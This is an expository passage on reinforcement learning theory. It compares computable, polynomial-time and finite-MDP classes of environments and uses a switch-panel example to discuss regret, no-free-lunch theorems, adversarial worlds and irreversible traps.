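# Choosing the class of worlds for reinforcement learning theory: computable environments, polynomial-time laws and Markov decision processes

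## What is a class of worlds, and what does a theory of learning agents use it for?

Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. The agent acts, something outside it responds, and a number called the reward records how good the outcome was. Theorists try to prove that an agent following a given procedure will end up doing well, even though it starts out ignorant of the world it is in. No procedure does well in every conceivable world, so each theorem holds only for a particular set of worlds, called a class, which the theorist has to choose before proving anything. A larger class is more likely to contain the world that the agent actually faces, but fewer strong theorems hold across it.

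The three main candidate classes are all the worlds that a computer program could simulate, the worlds whose laws a computer could run quickly, and the worlds that fit in a finite table of states and actions. Defining them precisely requires some terms, most of which are standard in the field.

### The loop of actions and observations

An agent and its environment interact in steps. At step t, the agent picks an action aₜ from a finite list, and the environment responds with an observation oₜ and a reward rₜ between 0 and 1. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008) illustrates this loop with a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is 1 dollar for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

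The history is the complete record of actions, observations and rewards so far, written a₁o₁r₁a₂o₂r₂ and so on. A policy is a rule π that takes a history h and gives a probability π(a | h) for each possible next action. An environment is a rule μ that takes the history and the action just chosen, and gives a probability μ(o, r | h, a) for each possible observation and reward. With fair coins, Legg's environment gives probability 1/2 to a win after the guess "1" and probability 1/4 to a win after "0" or "2", whatever happened in earlier rounds, so the best policy is always to guess 1. Because the whole history is an input, the definition also covers games in which the coins become more biased each time the player wins, or switch their bias on the thousandth toss. A policy can also depend on the whole history, so a player who suspects the coins are biased can count heads and change the guess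 accordingly.

A policy π and an environment μ together determine the probability of every history. This probability is the product π(a₁) · μ(o₁, r₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁r₁) · …, which alternates between the two until the history ends. Expected reward in a theorem is the average reward over histories, weighted by these probabilities.

This set-up assumes what Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, calls the dualistic model, in which the agent is separate from the environment and affects it only through its actions. Leike considers this accurate for a program that plays chess or a video game but often false for a real machine, which computes inside the world it acts on. All three candidate classes defined below make this assumption.

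### Adding up rewards

An agent should collect as much reward as it can, but which agent collects the most can depend on the period over which reward is counted. Legg compares two agents. The first immediately finds a way to earn 0.5 per step and sticks to it. The second spends 90 steps searching, earning an average of 0.1 per step, and then earns 1 per step from then on. The first agent is ahead after 100 steps, with 50 to the second's 19, but behind after 1,000 steps, with 500 to 919. We can rank the agents only after specifying how much later rewards count.

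One answer is to fix a horizon, a last step after which rewards no longer count. Another is discounting, which gives each reward a weight that shrinks with time. In the usual geometric scheme, the reward at step t has weight γᵗ, for some γ between 0 and 1. These weights have a finite sum, so the total discounted reward stays finite even if the agent runs forever. Legg calculates that the patient agent wins once γ exceeds roughly 0.991.

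Discounting introduces a horizon indirectly. Leike defines the effective horizon as the number of steps after which only a small fraction ε of the total weight remains. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that number is 459, and later rewards can hardly affect the total. The value of a policy π in an environment μ after history h, written V(π, μ, h), is the expected discounted reward from following π from that point on. Theorists rescale the weights at each step so that the remaining weights add up to 1. Without this rescaling, every value would approach zero over time, and good policies would eventually be indistinguishable from bad ones.

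### The environment class and the prior

If the agent knew μ, it could calculate the best policy, but it does not know μ. An environment class is a set M of environments for which a theorist claims that a theorem about agents holds. Leike states the general problem as choosing one policy that earns as much as possible in whichever member of M is the true environment. He deliberately leaves open how to trade a gain in one environment against a loss in another. The problem is realizable when the true environment belongs to M, and theorists mostly assume that it does.

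Much of the literature also uses the class as the agent's list of hypotheses. A prior w assigns each environment ν in M a weight w(ν), usually above zero, and the weights add up to 1. After each observation, the agent multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to the observation, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

A class with two members is enough to show how this works. Suppose that the coins in Legg's game are either fair or loaded so that each lands heads nine times in ten, and that the player gives each possibility weight 1/2. Two heads then have probability 0.53 (half of 0.25 plus half of 0.81) and one head has 0.34, so the best first guess is 2. If the first toss shows one head, the weight of the fair coins rises to about 0.74. One head now has probability 0.42 and two heads 0.40, so the best guess changes to 1. If the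 coins were loaded in some third way, outside the class, the player would still shift weight between the two hypotheses by the same rule, although both would be false.

The player in this game sees the coins whatever the guess, so learning doesn't require giving up any reward. Usually it does. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a tutorial from the agent foundations literature, describes a bird that steps on levers, each of which delivers seeds with its own fixed, hidden probability. The bird learns about a lever only by stepping on it, and each time it tries a poor lever, it misses a chance to use a good one. This tension between exploring and using what one already knows arises throughout the theory of learning agents.

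### Four kinds of guarantee

"Doing well across M" can mean several things, and a class that supports one guarantee may rule out another.

A policy π is Bayes-optimal for a prior w if it maximises Σ w(ν) V(π, ν, h₀), the average of its values in the environments ν, weighted by the prior, where h₀ is the empty history. The player who guessed 2 and then 1 was Bayes-optimal for the prior given above. The definition does not compare the policy's value with what was achievable in the true environment, so a Bayes-optimal agent may earn very little there if the prior gave that environment a tiny weight.

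Regret measures how much worse off the bird is than an all-knowing bird facing the same levers. Formally, the regret up to time T is the expected total reward of the best policy for μ minus that of the agent's policy, both over the first T steps and normally without discounting. Some regret is unavoidable, because the agent has to find things out. The guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than T, so the average loss per step tends to zero. For instance, if the regret is 10√T, the agent has lost an average of 0.1 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.01 per step after a million. A class is learnable if a single policy has sublinear regret in every member of it.

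Theorists disagree about which of these two standards should define a good agent. *computational complexity of rl with traps*, a LessWrong post, reports one such discussion, in which a regret condition becomes problematic once the class contains traps (lower-reward situations from which the agent cannot return), while Bayes-optimality remains well defined. The post also raises the computation needed to find a Bayes-optimal policy as a problem for Bayes-optimality.

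Asymptotic optimality requires the value of the agent's policy to approach the best achievable value as the history grows, but sets no limit on how long this takes. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) uses the weak version, which requires only that the average gap between these values over the first n steps vanish as n grows. An agent that keeps exploring forever at lengthening intervals can still satisfy this version.

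Whether an agent meets the definition can depend on which history the definition refers to. Leike and Aslanides and colleagues compare the agent with the best policy starting from the situation the agent's own actions have led to. An agent that ruined its prospects on the first day can meet this standard, because even the best policy earns little from there. Legg's older notion of a self-optimising agent compares the agent's prospects with those of an optimal agent that has chosen well from the start. The ruined agent fails by that standard, as it does under regret.

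The fourth guarantee is a bound on the number of mistakes, known as sample complexity. Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013), in *The Sample-Complexity of General Reinforcement Learning*, count a step as a mistake when the value of the agent's policy falls short of the best achievable value by more than a chosen tolerance ε. A policy has sample complexity Λ over the class M if, in every environment in M, the number of mistakes exceeds Λ with probability less than δ, a small number chosen in advance. Unlike asymptotic optimality, this gives a number to compare with the agent's lifetime. It does not limit when the mistakes occur, so some may come after a long stretch without any. It also shares the weakness about ruined agents, because Lattimore and colleagues measure the shortfall from the history the agent has actually reached.

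### The switch world, and planning as against learning

The example used from here on is a small world consisting of a panel of n switches, each on or off. At every step the agent sees the whole panel and either flips one switch or waits. It receives reward 1 at each step that leaves the panel in one particular setting, the goal, and reward 0 at every other step. Nothing is random, and flipping the same switch again undoes any flip. With n = 30 there are 31 actions and 2³⁰ settings, a little over a billion.

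If the agent has a full description of this world, including the goal, its task is planning, which means finding a good policy for a known environment. It compares the panel with the goal, flips each wrong switch, and then waits. This takes at most 30 flips. If the goal is hidden, the task is learning, which means finding a good policy for an unknown environment by acting in it. The agent then faces a class of 2³⁰ environments, one for each possible goal, and from a reward of 0 it can infer only that the current setting is not the right one.

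Planning and learning use different resources. In the tutorial slides *Algorithmic Aspects of Reinforcement Learning I*, Moitra calls planning a computational problem and learning a statistical one, because a planner uses computing time on a given description of the world, while a learner uses a limited number of interactions with it. A learner commonly builds a model from its experience and then plans within it, but a theorem about one task need not carry over to the other. A class of worlds may allow learning from few interactions and still leave the agent with a planning problem that no computer could finish. A result that counts only interactions will not show this.

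### Three candidate classes

The first candidate contains every computable environment. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer: a device with a finite table of instructions and an unlimited tape of cells, which at each step reads one cell, writes a symbol there, moves one cell left or right, and passes to its next instruction. Simple as it is, it can compute whatever any ordinary programming language can, given enough time and tape. A function is computable if some Turing machine works out its value for every input and then stops. An environment is computable if some machine, given any history, action, possible response and desired precision, stops with the probability of that response to that precision. Speed does not matter, nor does the amount of tape. The class does leave things out. No machine can decide for every program whether the program will eventually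 stop, as Alan Turing proved in 1936, so an environment that pays the agent at step t for guessing correctly whether the t-th program stops has perfectly definite rules and is not computable. AIXI, the best-known agent in this part of the theory, has a prior that spreads over the computable environments. For the switch world, the description that matters here is a program:

```
set panel[1..30] to 0
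repeat forever:
    read action a          (0 = wait, 1 to 30 = flip that switch)
    if a > 0: panel[a] = 1 - panel[a]
    reward = 1 if panel equals goal, otherwise 0
    output panel and reward
```

The second candidate adds a limit on speed. The environment's state is a string of bits, and a transition rule gives the probabilities of the next state and the reward from the current state and action. A procedure runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on an input of length n never exceeds some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. Exponential functions eventually grow much faster than polynomials. When n doubles from 30 to 60, n³ rises from 27,000 to 216,000, while 2ⁿ rises from about a billion to about a billion billion. Computer scientists write P for the class of problems with polynomial-time solutions and treat these problems as "tractable", as the blog post *how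 hard is rl* (2018) does. The second class contains the environments whose transition rule a computer can run in polynomial time, where n is the length of the state's description. The agent may see the whole state or only a signal that the environment computes from it, also in polynomial time. In the switch world, the state has 30 bits, and the rule inverts the bit that the action names, then compares the result with the goal. This takes a few passes over the string, so doubling the number of switches roughly doubles the work. The limit applies to each step of the environment, not to the time the agent needs to find a good policy.

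The third candidate is the class of finite Markov decision processes, or MDPs. As Moitra describes it, an MDP has a set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, rewards, transition probabilities, and a horizon. The agent sees the state, and the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. In a small example from Legg, a pebble sits on a ring of 20 cells, the agent chooses clockwise or anticlockwise, a die decides how far the pebble moves, and two of the cells give a reward. Twenty states and two actions make a table of 40 rows, each listing the possible next cells and their probabilities. Regret bounds for such worlds typically depend on the number of states and actions. The same kind of table for the switch world with n = 30 needs 2³⁰ × 31 rows, about 33 billion. At 30 bits for the next state and one for the reward, it would fill about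 129 gigabytes, and adding one switch would more than double its size.

The switch world is not unusual in this respect. As *how hard is rl* notes, the number of states often grows exponentially with the number of variables that make up a state. The Atari 2600 games console has only 128 bytes of memory, from which Leike calculates that any of its games has at most 256¹²⁸ states. That number has 309 digits, although a game can reach only a tiny fraction of those states.

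### How the classes nest

Every finite MDP whose probabilities and rewards are rational numbers belongs to the second class, because a computer can store its table and look up any row in a bounded number of steps, which is within a polynomial limit. Requiring rational numbers excludes cases such as a coin whose bias, written in binary, encodes the answers to the halting problem. That coin is a one-state MDP, but no machine can calculate its odds to arbitrary precision. The second class lies inside the first, because a machine that can run the transition rule can also follow every path the state might have taken and add up the probabilities, however long that takes.

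Both inclusions are strict. If a switch panel gains a switch every time the agent collects a reward, the rule stays fast, but the state can grow without limit, so no finite table contains it. Now suppose an environment shows the agent chess positions on n-by-n boards, for any n, and rewards it for saying correctly whether White can force a win. This environment is computable because a program can settle every position by exhaustive search. But the number of steps needed to solve the general problem provably grows exponentially, so no polynomial-time rule could compute the rewards.

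The switch world belongs to all three classes, and its three descriptions define the same environment. They measure its size differently, as a few lines of program, 30 bits of state, or 33 billion rows. The polynomial limit excludes no single finite world, because a large enough constant in the polynomial covers the whole table. The limit restricts only worlds whose states can grow without bound, or families of worlds, such as panels with n = 10, 100 and 1,000 switches, when the same polynomial must hold for every member.

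The third class is narrow mainly because its MDPs must be finite. Legg shows how to turn an environment that depends on the last n observations and actions into an ordinary MDP by treating each possible stretch of n steps as a state. One can also treat the entire history as the state. The next response then depends only on the state and the action, by definition, so an MDP with unlimited states can represent any environment, including the uncomputable ones. Leike makes the corresponding point about partially observable MDPs, in which the agent sees only a signal of the state. Treating histories as states is of little help to a learner, because algorithms for finite MDPs usually estimate each transition probability by returning to the same state many times and counting what follows. A history only gets longer, so, as Lattimore and colleagues point out, the agent never visits such a state twice.

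## Why is it hard to say which worlds an agent may face?

A theorist cannot avoid choosing a class of environments by proving results about all of them. For any policy, we can construct an environment in which it earns no reward, even with only two actions and no randomness.

### A world built against the agent

Take a policy π that chooses between two actions, up and down. After each history h, the world works out which action π would take, and pays for the other one:

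reward = 1 if a ≠ π(h), and 0 if a = π(h)

An agent that follows π earns 0 at every step. A policy that always does the opposite of what π would do earns 1 at every step, so the regret of π after T steps is T, the largest it can be. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses this world to prove that no computable policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal across the computable environments. The world contains no traps, since the better action is available at every step.

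Such a world can look ordinary. Suppose π starts with up, repeats an action that was just rewarded, and switches otherwise. This rule is sensible if one of the two actions is reliably better. The world built against π rewards down on the first step, up on the second, down on the third, and so on, whatever the agent does. The agent always takes the action that would have been rewarded one step earlier, so it never receives a reward. An agent that could represent "the reward alternates" would soon collect it every time, but π looks back only one step.

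As a program, the world consists of the policy plus a few lines:

```
repeat forever:
    guess = policy(history)
    read action a
    reward = 1 if a differs from guess, otherwise 0
    output reward, and add a and reward to history
```

Nearly all the computation happens in the second line, so the world has the same computational limits as the policy. If π is computable, the world is too, and it belongs to the first candidate class. If π runs in polynomial time in the length of the history, so does the world's transition rule, with the history as its state, and the world belongs to the second class. If π has a finite memory, the world needs only a copy of that memory as its state. The repeat-or-switch rule has two memory settings, so with two actions the world's table has four rows. The agent does not see this state, so the world is a finite POMDP. If π responds only to the current state,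 the world can let the agent observe its state, and it is then an ordinary finite MDP.

In each case the agent fails in a world only slightly more complex than itself. It can avoid this only by exceeding the limit that defines the class. Lattimore and Hutter note that the construction generally doesn't work against an incomputable policy, because the world built from that policy is also incomputable and so outside the class. Similarly, a learner that keeps ever-growing counts of what it has seen needs unlimited memory, so the world built against it has no finite table and does not rule out a theorem about finite MDPs.

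### How complex a predictor has to be

Lattimore and Hutter credit the idea to Legg's earlier work on prediction, a simpler problem. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg considers programs that read the first bits of an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next. A predictor learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. The complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it (its Kolmogorov complexity), and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses. Given any predictor, one can generate a sequence by always writing the opposite of the predictor's next guess. The predictor gets every bit of this sequence wrong, although the sequence is at most a constant c bits more complex than the predictor.

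Legg turns this into a lower bound on the predictor's complexity. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n. It does not learn the sequence built against it, so that sequence must have complexity above n. Since the sequence is at most c bits more complex than the predictor, the predictor's complexity must exceed n − c.

This is close to the best possible bound, because Legg also describes a predictor of roughly n + 2 log₂ n bits that can learn to predict every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. It runs all these programs side by side and follows one whose output agrees with the data so far. Some of the programs get stuck and never produce another bit, so the predictor cannot wait for all of them. Instead, it stores the number of programs that do not get stuck and waits for only that many. For n = 1,000, this number takes about 1,021 bits to write down in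 Legg's coding. No general method can calculate the number, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but does not provide a way to build it.

Under this bound, a simple learner may succeed in some very complex worlds, but it cannot succeed in all worlds up to a complexity well above its own. For example, a predictor that always guesses 0 can learn a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever, even though the sequence is far more complex than the predictor. Considering only worlds that run quickly does not avoid the bound. As Legg points out, inverting a bit takes almost no computation, so the argument still works if complexity includes the time needed to produce each bit.

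Randomising its guesses helps a predictor only a little. The program that generates the sequence estimates which bit the predictor is more likely to guess and outputs the opposite one, so the predictor does no better than chance. Lattimore and Hutter's theorem does not settle the case of randomised agents, but the same change to their world would limit such an agent to about half the available reward.

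Legg's final result matters for any theory meant to prove things about agents. Beyond a moderate level of complexity, powerful predictors exist, but because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, mathematicians working in a fixed formal system cannot prove that any particular one is powerful.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems count worlds instead of exhibiting a single bad one. This answers the objection that the defeating world is contrived because rewards in nature do not usually depend on an agent's program. Wolpert and Macready published the version for search problems in 1997, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) restates it and discusses what it means.

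A searcher looks for a good value of an unknown function by trying one point after another. Suppose there are three boxes, each containing a 0 or a 1, and the searcher wants a 1. There are eight ways to fill the boxes, and the searcher can choose each box based on what it has already found. Whatever its method, it finds its first 1 in the first box it opens in four of the eight fillings, in the second box in two, and in the third in one. The remaining filling contains only 0s. For any method, each of the eight possible sequences of results comes from exactly one filling, so any score that depends only on the results has the same average over the eight fillings for every searcher.

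The same counting applies to agents. Suppose all deterministic worlds that give a reward of 0 or 1 after each history and action, up to step T, have equal weight. A history never repeats, so each reward is in effect a fresh coin toss, and every policy gets a total reward of T/2 on average. The switch world is easier because its class contains only one world for each possible goal, but equal weights still give the agent no guidance on where to look. With 30 switches, an agent that never revisits a setting tries about 537 million settings on average before it finds the goal, whatever order it uses.

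Wolpert gives all functions equal weight to compare methods, without claiming that they are equally likely in reality. If a method beats random search on one set of functions, it must lose to random search by the same total on all the others. A method that climbs towards higher values therefore has no general advantage over one that descends, even when the aim is to find a high value. Although the totals balance, Wolpert notes that one method can beat another by a certain amount on some functions even if the other never wins by that amount on any function. He speculates that such differences might eventually justify some widely used rules of thumb.

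Even trusting whatever has worked before rests on an assumption of this kind. Wolpert imagines two scientists who test the same set of learning methods on held-out data. One then uses the most accurate method, which is called cross-validation, and the other uses the least accurate. Averaged over all possible target functions, the two predict unseen cases equally well. No scientist would choose the second procedure, but Wolpert says that nobody has formalised the assumption about the world that justifies the first.

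One method outperforms another when it better matches the problems that actually occur. Wolpert observes that designers usually assume such a match without stating it, by restricting their attention to a class of problems. A theorist who chooses an environment class makes the same assumption explicitly. The theorist has to argue for a particular weighting of the possible functions. Saying that some functions are more likely than others in the real world is not enough, because all methods again perform equally when Wolpert averages over all possible weightings.

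*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) distinguishes these averages from absolute results, which use no weighting and show that every learner fails somewhere. The textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) derives an absolute result from an average one. If labels are chosen by coin toss, any learner is wrong, on average, on half of the examples it has not seen, so for each learner some particular labelling must make it wrong about that often.

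Belot also shows that any method for guessing the next bit of an infinite sequence fails on vastly more sequences than it learns. After the method's last mistake on a sequence, its guesses determine the rest, so a finite opening stretch is enough to identify each sequence it learns. One can number all the finite stretches 1, 2, 3 and so on, but no such numbering covers all infinite sequences. There is also no best method. Belot quotes an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam that for any learning machine, one can build a second that learns everything the first can, as well as the pattern that defeated the first, but the second machine has a defeating pattern of its own.

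### Classes that are too narrow

Some restriction is unavoidable, but a theorist who restricts the class until a clean theorem comes out may end up with a theorem about an agent that learns nothing. Suppose the class contains only mazes without loops, and the agent succeeds if it ever reaches the exit. An agent that keeps its left hand on the wall eventually walks down every corridor and back, so it succeeds in every maze in the class without a map or any learning. In a maze with loops, the exit can lie beside a block of wall disconnected from the wall the agent is following, and the agent then circles forever.

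The switch world can have the same problem. If every panel in the class has "all on" as its goal, the rule "flip the first switch that is off, and otherwise wait" has zero regret on every panel, whether it has ten switches or a thousand. The class satisfies the definition of learnable even though the agent has nothing to learn. The agent structure problem is whether doing well across many worlds requires an internal model and a way of planning with it. Classes like this are particularly unhelpful for that problem because the wall-follower does well without either.

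### Simple worlds, and what the simplicity belongs to

Favouring simple worlds is a natural compromise between allowing every conceivable world and allowing only loop-free mazes. Lattimore and Hutter argue for this in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). They object that the uniform weighting makes past data worthless as evidence. Under that weighting, even if the sky has been blue for a thousand years, green is as likely as blue tomorrow. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) adds that a uniform weighting over functions puts the vast majority of its weight on nearly random functions. It instead proposes a uniform weighting over computer programs, which it considers justified if a program generated the target.

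Wolpert replies that this replaces one prior with another, and that the no-free-lunch theorems are consistent with some methods doing better under a particular prior. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A preference for short programs is much more plausible than a preference for noise, but it is still an assumption about the world, and the theorems give no reason to adopt it.

It also leaves open what the program should describe. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) observes that AIXI applies Occam's razor to the relation between the agent's actions and its observations. Physicists instead apply it to the equations for particles or fields. Equations for the colour values at points on a person's retina would, according to Kosoy, be "horrifically complicated". So a world with short laws can produce observations that are very hard to describe directly.

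If the agent sees the switch panel only through a camera with 1,000 black or white pixels, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible images, a number with 302 digits. The law of the panel is still a few lines of program, but a rule that predicts pixels from earlier pixels has to account for the lamp, the shadows and the angle of the lens. This difficulty comes from describing the image instead of the panel. Changing the programming language would not remove it, since that changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant.

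A program can compute the camera's images indirectly, by simulating the panel and the room and then calculating what the camera sees. This takes extra instructions that specify where the camera is and how it turns light into pixels. If the class allows unlimited computing time, this method is always available for a world with computable laws. With a polynomial limit, the simulation can still be fast relative to the length of its state, but for the real world that state might have to describe a great deal of matter. A finite table indexed by images is the worst choice, because it is enormous and a single image may not determine what happens next. The same world can therefore count as simple or complex depending on which of these descriptions the theorist chooses.

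### Four criteria

No class of worlds is neutral, so we have to compare the candidates by what each allows and excludes. Four criteria are useful for this, and most are based on requirements that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* sets for a prior that a real agent could use.

Coverage is the degree to which the class contains worlds as varied and complicated as those the agent may meet. It is poor for the loop-free mazes and good for the computable environments, though even these exclude some well-defined worlds.

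Learnability concerns whether one policy can achieve sublinear regret, or another such guarantee, in every member of the class, and how much experience this takes. Lattimore and colleagues give an algorithm that works for any N environments listed in advance. It looks for a policy whose rewards two of the remaining environments predict very differently, follows that policy for a while, and eliminates an environment once the observed rewards differ too much from its predictions. When the remaining environments give roughly the same predictions, it acts as if one of them were the true environment. With high probability, the algorithm is nearly optimal on all but about N log² N steps, multiplied by factors for the tolerance and the discounting, and no algorithm can do much better in general. For the switch world with a hidden goal, N is 2³⁰, so the guarantee allows more than a billion steps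 that aren't nearly optimal. An infinite class generally has no finite bound unless, for any tolerance, some finite list of environments approximates every member.

Planning time is the computing time needed to find a good policy for an environment in the class once the agent knows which one it faces. Kosoy suggests one standard for feasibility, which is that this time be at most polynomial in the lengths of the history and the environment's description. Very broad classes can fail this standard so badly that no amount of computing time is enough. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) considers semicomputable environments, whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, though it can't generally determine how close its estimates are. No algorithm can find even a nearly optimal policy for every such environment.

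The last criterion is whether the class can contain the agent's real surroundings, including other agents. Kosoy notes that even the class of all computable environments leaves out a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable. Ordinary programs have a related problem, because if Alice and Bob each predict the other by simulation, neither simulation ever finishes. An agent that considers only worlds that take less computation to run than it does will also leave out any world that contains an equally demanding agent or is large enough to contain its own hardware.

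Adding other agents to the class can make it unlearnable. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. A player who can run a deterministic opponent's program wins every round. For the opponent, that player is the defeating world from the start of this argument, so a class that contains such a player for every policy is not learnable.

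## Why do irreversible mistakes defeat learning in every one of these classes?

When mistakes are irreversible, two small, fixed worlds are enough to defeat every policy, including randomised and uncomputable ones. This makes irreversible mistakes a more basic obstacle than worlds built against a particular agent. Such a world has to be tailored to the agent's policy, and the agent can sometimes avoid defeat by being more complex than the class of worlds allows.

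### Two buttons

The example goes back to Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005). An agent faces two buttons, A and B, and must press one at the first step. In world X, button A leads to reward 1 at every step from then on, and button B leads to reward 0 forever. In world Y the buttons are swapped. The agent knows all of this except which world it is in, and it can't observe anything before pressing that would distinguish the two.

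Suppose a policy presses A with probability p, and count rewards over T = 1,000 steps. The best policy for either world earns 1,000, so the regrets are:

regret in X = 1,000 × (1 − p)
regret in Y = 1,000 × p

The two regrets add up to 1,000 whatever p is, so the regret in the worse of the two worlds is at least 500. A policy with p = 0.9 has a regret of 100 in X and 900 in Y. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected regret of 500 in both, which is the lowest possible worst case, although the regret in any single run is either 0 or 1,000. Over T steps the worse regret is at least T/2, so no policy has sublinear regret in both worlds. The agent finds out which world it is in after one step, but by then it can't use the information.

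Each world has three states (the start, the good outcome and the bad one) and two actions, so its table has only six rows. Both worlds are therefore finite MDPs and belong to all three candidate classes. Limiting the length or running time of the environment's program does not help, because almost any limit that admits interesting worlds also admits these two. Enlarging the class doesn't help either, because a policy that fails on this pair of worlds also fails on any class that contains them.

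The same problem arises even when the agent is free to do nothing and only one of many actions is fatal. Suppose that one switch on the 30-switch panel is wired to a fuse, and flipping it permanently cuts off all reward. The agent does not know which switch this is. The panel starts in some setting other than the goal, and the agent can reach the goal without touching the fused switch. Until the agent flips a switch, it sees the same panel and a reward of 0 whichever switch has the fuse. If it never flips one, it earns nothing. If it does, at least one switch has a probability of 1/30 or more of being flipped first, and in the world where that switch has the fuse, the agent has at least that probability of earning nothing. In some world in the class, the agent therefore loses about T/30 or more on average. This loss is smaller than with the two buttons, but it still grows in proportion to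 T.

Weaker guarantees are still possible. Leike proves that Thompson sampling, a standard learning method, is asymptotically optimal in any countable class of environments. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for it for a while, updates the weights, and draws again. With equal weights on X and Y, this agent presses the wrong button with probability one half. It is still asymptotically optimal because asymptotic optimality, unlike regret, doesn't count damage already done.

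### Worlds that forgive

One way to restore learning is to admit only worlds in which the agent can undo its mistakes. For finite MDPs, the usual condition is that the MDP is communicating, which means that for any two states, some policy gets from the first to the second in a finite expected number of steps. The diameter is then finite. The ordinary switch world has diameter n, because the state farthest from any setting is its opposite, which takes n flips to reach. The two-button worlds have infinite diameter, so regret bounds with the diameter as a factor give no guarantee for them.

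Requiring a finite diameter excludes some harmless worlds. Suppose a robot leaves its packaging on the first day and can never get back in. The diameter is then infinite, but the robot has lost nothing. The agent only needs to be able to return to a high level of reward from any state.

Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *Asymptotic Learnability of Reinforcement Problems with Arbitrary Dependence*, turn this idea into a condition called value-stability, which does not mention states at all. Imagine that person A has spent k steps acting badly and then learns what the true environment is. Person B has acted optimally from the start. The environment is value-stable if A can nearly match B's rewards from then on, whatever A did before. Formally, for every history of length k and every ε > 0, A has a policy for which

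P(B's reward − A's reward over the next n steps > d(k, ε) + nε) ≤ φ(n, ε)

where B's reward stands for a fixed sequence of numbers whose average tends to the best achievable average. The function d is the cost of recovery and must grow more slowly than k. The function φ bounds the chance of a larger loss, and its sum over all n must be finite. A finite communicating MDP satisfies the condition, because A needs only a bounded expected time to travel to a state that the optimal policy visits, so the cost of recovery does not grow with k. The robot's world satisfies it too. Ryabko and Hutter also construct value-stable worlds that no finite POMDP can represent, starting from a slot machine with infinitely many arms.

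Their main theorem holds that for any countable class of value-stable environments, one policy achieves the best possible long-run average reward in every member. If the worlds are deterministic, the agent numbers the environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history so far. From time to time it tests a rival environment in which a higher average reward is possible, by acting optimally for the rival and checking whether the reward arrives. After finitely many rounds, the history contradicts one of the two, and the agent eliminates it. The true environment has a finite number on the list, so it becomes the working hypothesis after finitely many eliminations. The agent keeps testing rivals after that, but recovering from a test at step k takes far fewer than k steps, so the tests hardly affect the average.

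*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (Ryabko and Hutter, 2008) adds a weaker condition called recoverability. An environment is recoverable if, after any history, the agent can still reach the same upper limiting average reward as an optimal policy, however long this takes. The upper limiting average is the highest level to which the running average keeps returning. For any countable class of recoverable environments, a single policy comes as close as desired to the best average infinitely often, though it may fall well below it in between.

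A world can be recoverable without being value-stable. Suppose that a wrong action at step k stops all reward for the next k steps. The agent can always recover, but if it tests a wrong action at step 1,000, it gets no reward until step 2,000, by which time its average reward has halved. If it keeps testing, it will keep suffering such falls. The world would be value-stable if the penalty lasted only √k steps. A test at step 10,000 would then stop reward for about 100 steps, and the effect on the average would disappear over time.

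Leike also uses the word recoverability, but for a condition on discounted value. The condition compares two agents, one that follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the best one, and one that follows the best policy throughout. The environment is recoverable if the gap between their expected values at step t shrinks to zero as t grows. Leike proves that, under some conditions on the discounting, asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret in such an environment, so Thompson sampling has sublinear regret there.

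Whether a world meets this condition depends heavily on how the agent discounts. In the switch world with n = 30, the worst policy can leave the panel in the setting opposite to the goal, 30 flips away. With γ = 0.99, the best value from there is 0.99²⁹, or about 0.75, compared with 1 for an agent already at the goal. This gap of about 0.25 does not shrink over time, so the switch world fails the condition even though every flip is reversible. It meets the condition if the discounting changes over time so that the effective horizon keeps lengthening, because 30 flips then become a negligible part of that horizon.

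### Why the list has to be countable

A class is countable if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The computable environments are countable because each has a program, and programs are finite strings, which can be listed in order. The class of all value-stable environments is not countable, and the theorem does not extend to it. The world built against a policy π, which always rewards the action π does not take, is value-stable because past errors do not reduce the rewards available later. Every deterministic policy therefore earns 0 in some value-stable world.

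The same construction limits the theorem's practical use. The computable value-stable environments form a countable class, so some policy succeeds in all of them. No computable policy can, because the environment built to defeat it would also be computable and value-stable. Requiring environments to be forgiving therefore removes the problem of traps, but an environment that matches the agent's complexity can still make it fail.

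Countability matters for probabilistic worlds as well. There the agent can't just rule out environments that contradict the history, so Ryabko and Hutter use the ratio of the probability each environment gives the history to the history's probability under a weighted mixture of the whole class. If the true environment has positive weight, its ratio stays above some positive number. But the mixture cannot give positive weight to every member of an uncountable class. Some uncountable classes are still learnable. Learning algorithms were already known for the finite communicating MDPs, which are uncountable because their probabilities can be any real numbers between 0 and 1. The 2008 paper left open the problem of finding a necessary and sufficient condition for learnability that doesn't assume countability.

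### Restrict the worlds, or give up the guarantee

In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy and Jessica Taylor, two researchers in agent foundations, discussed whether a theory should assume a forgiving world. Their exchange was about the first version of the research programme that *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* later updated.

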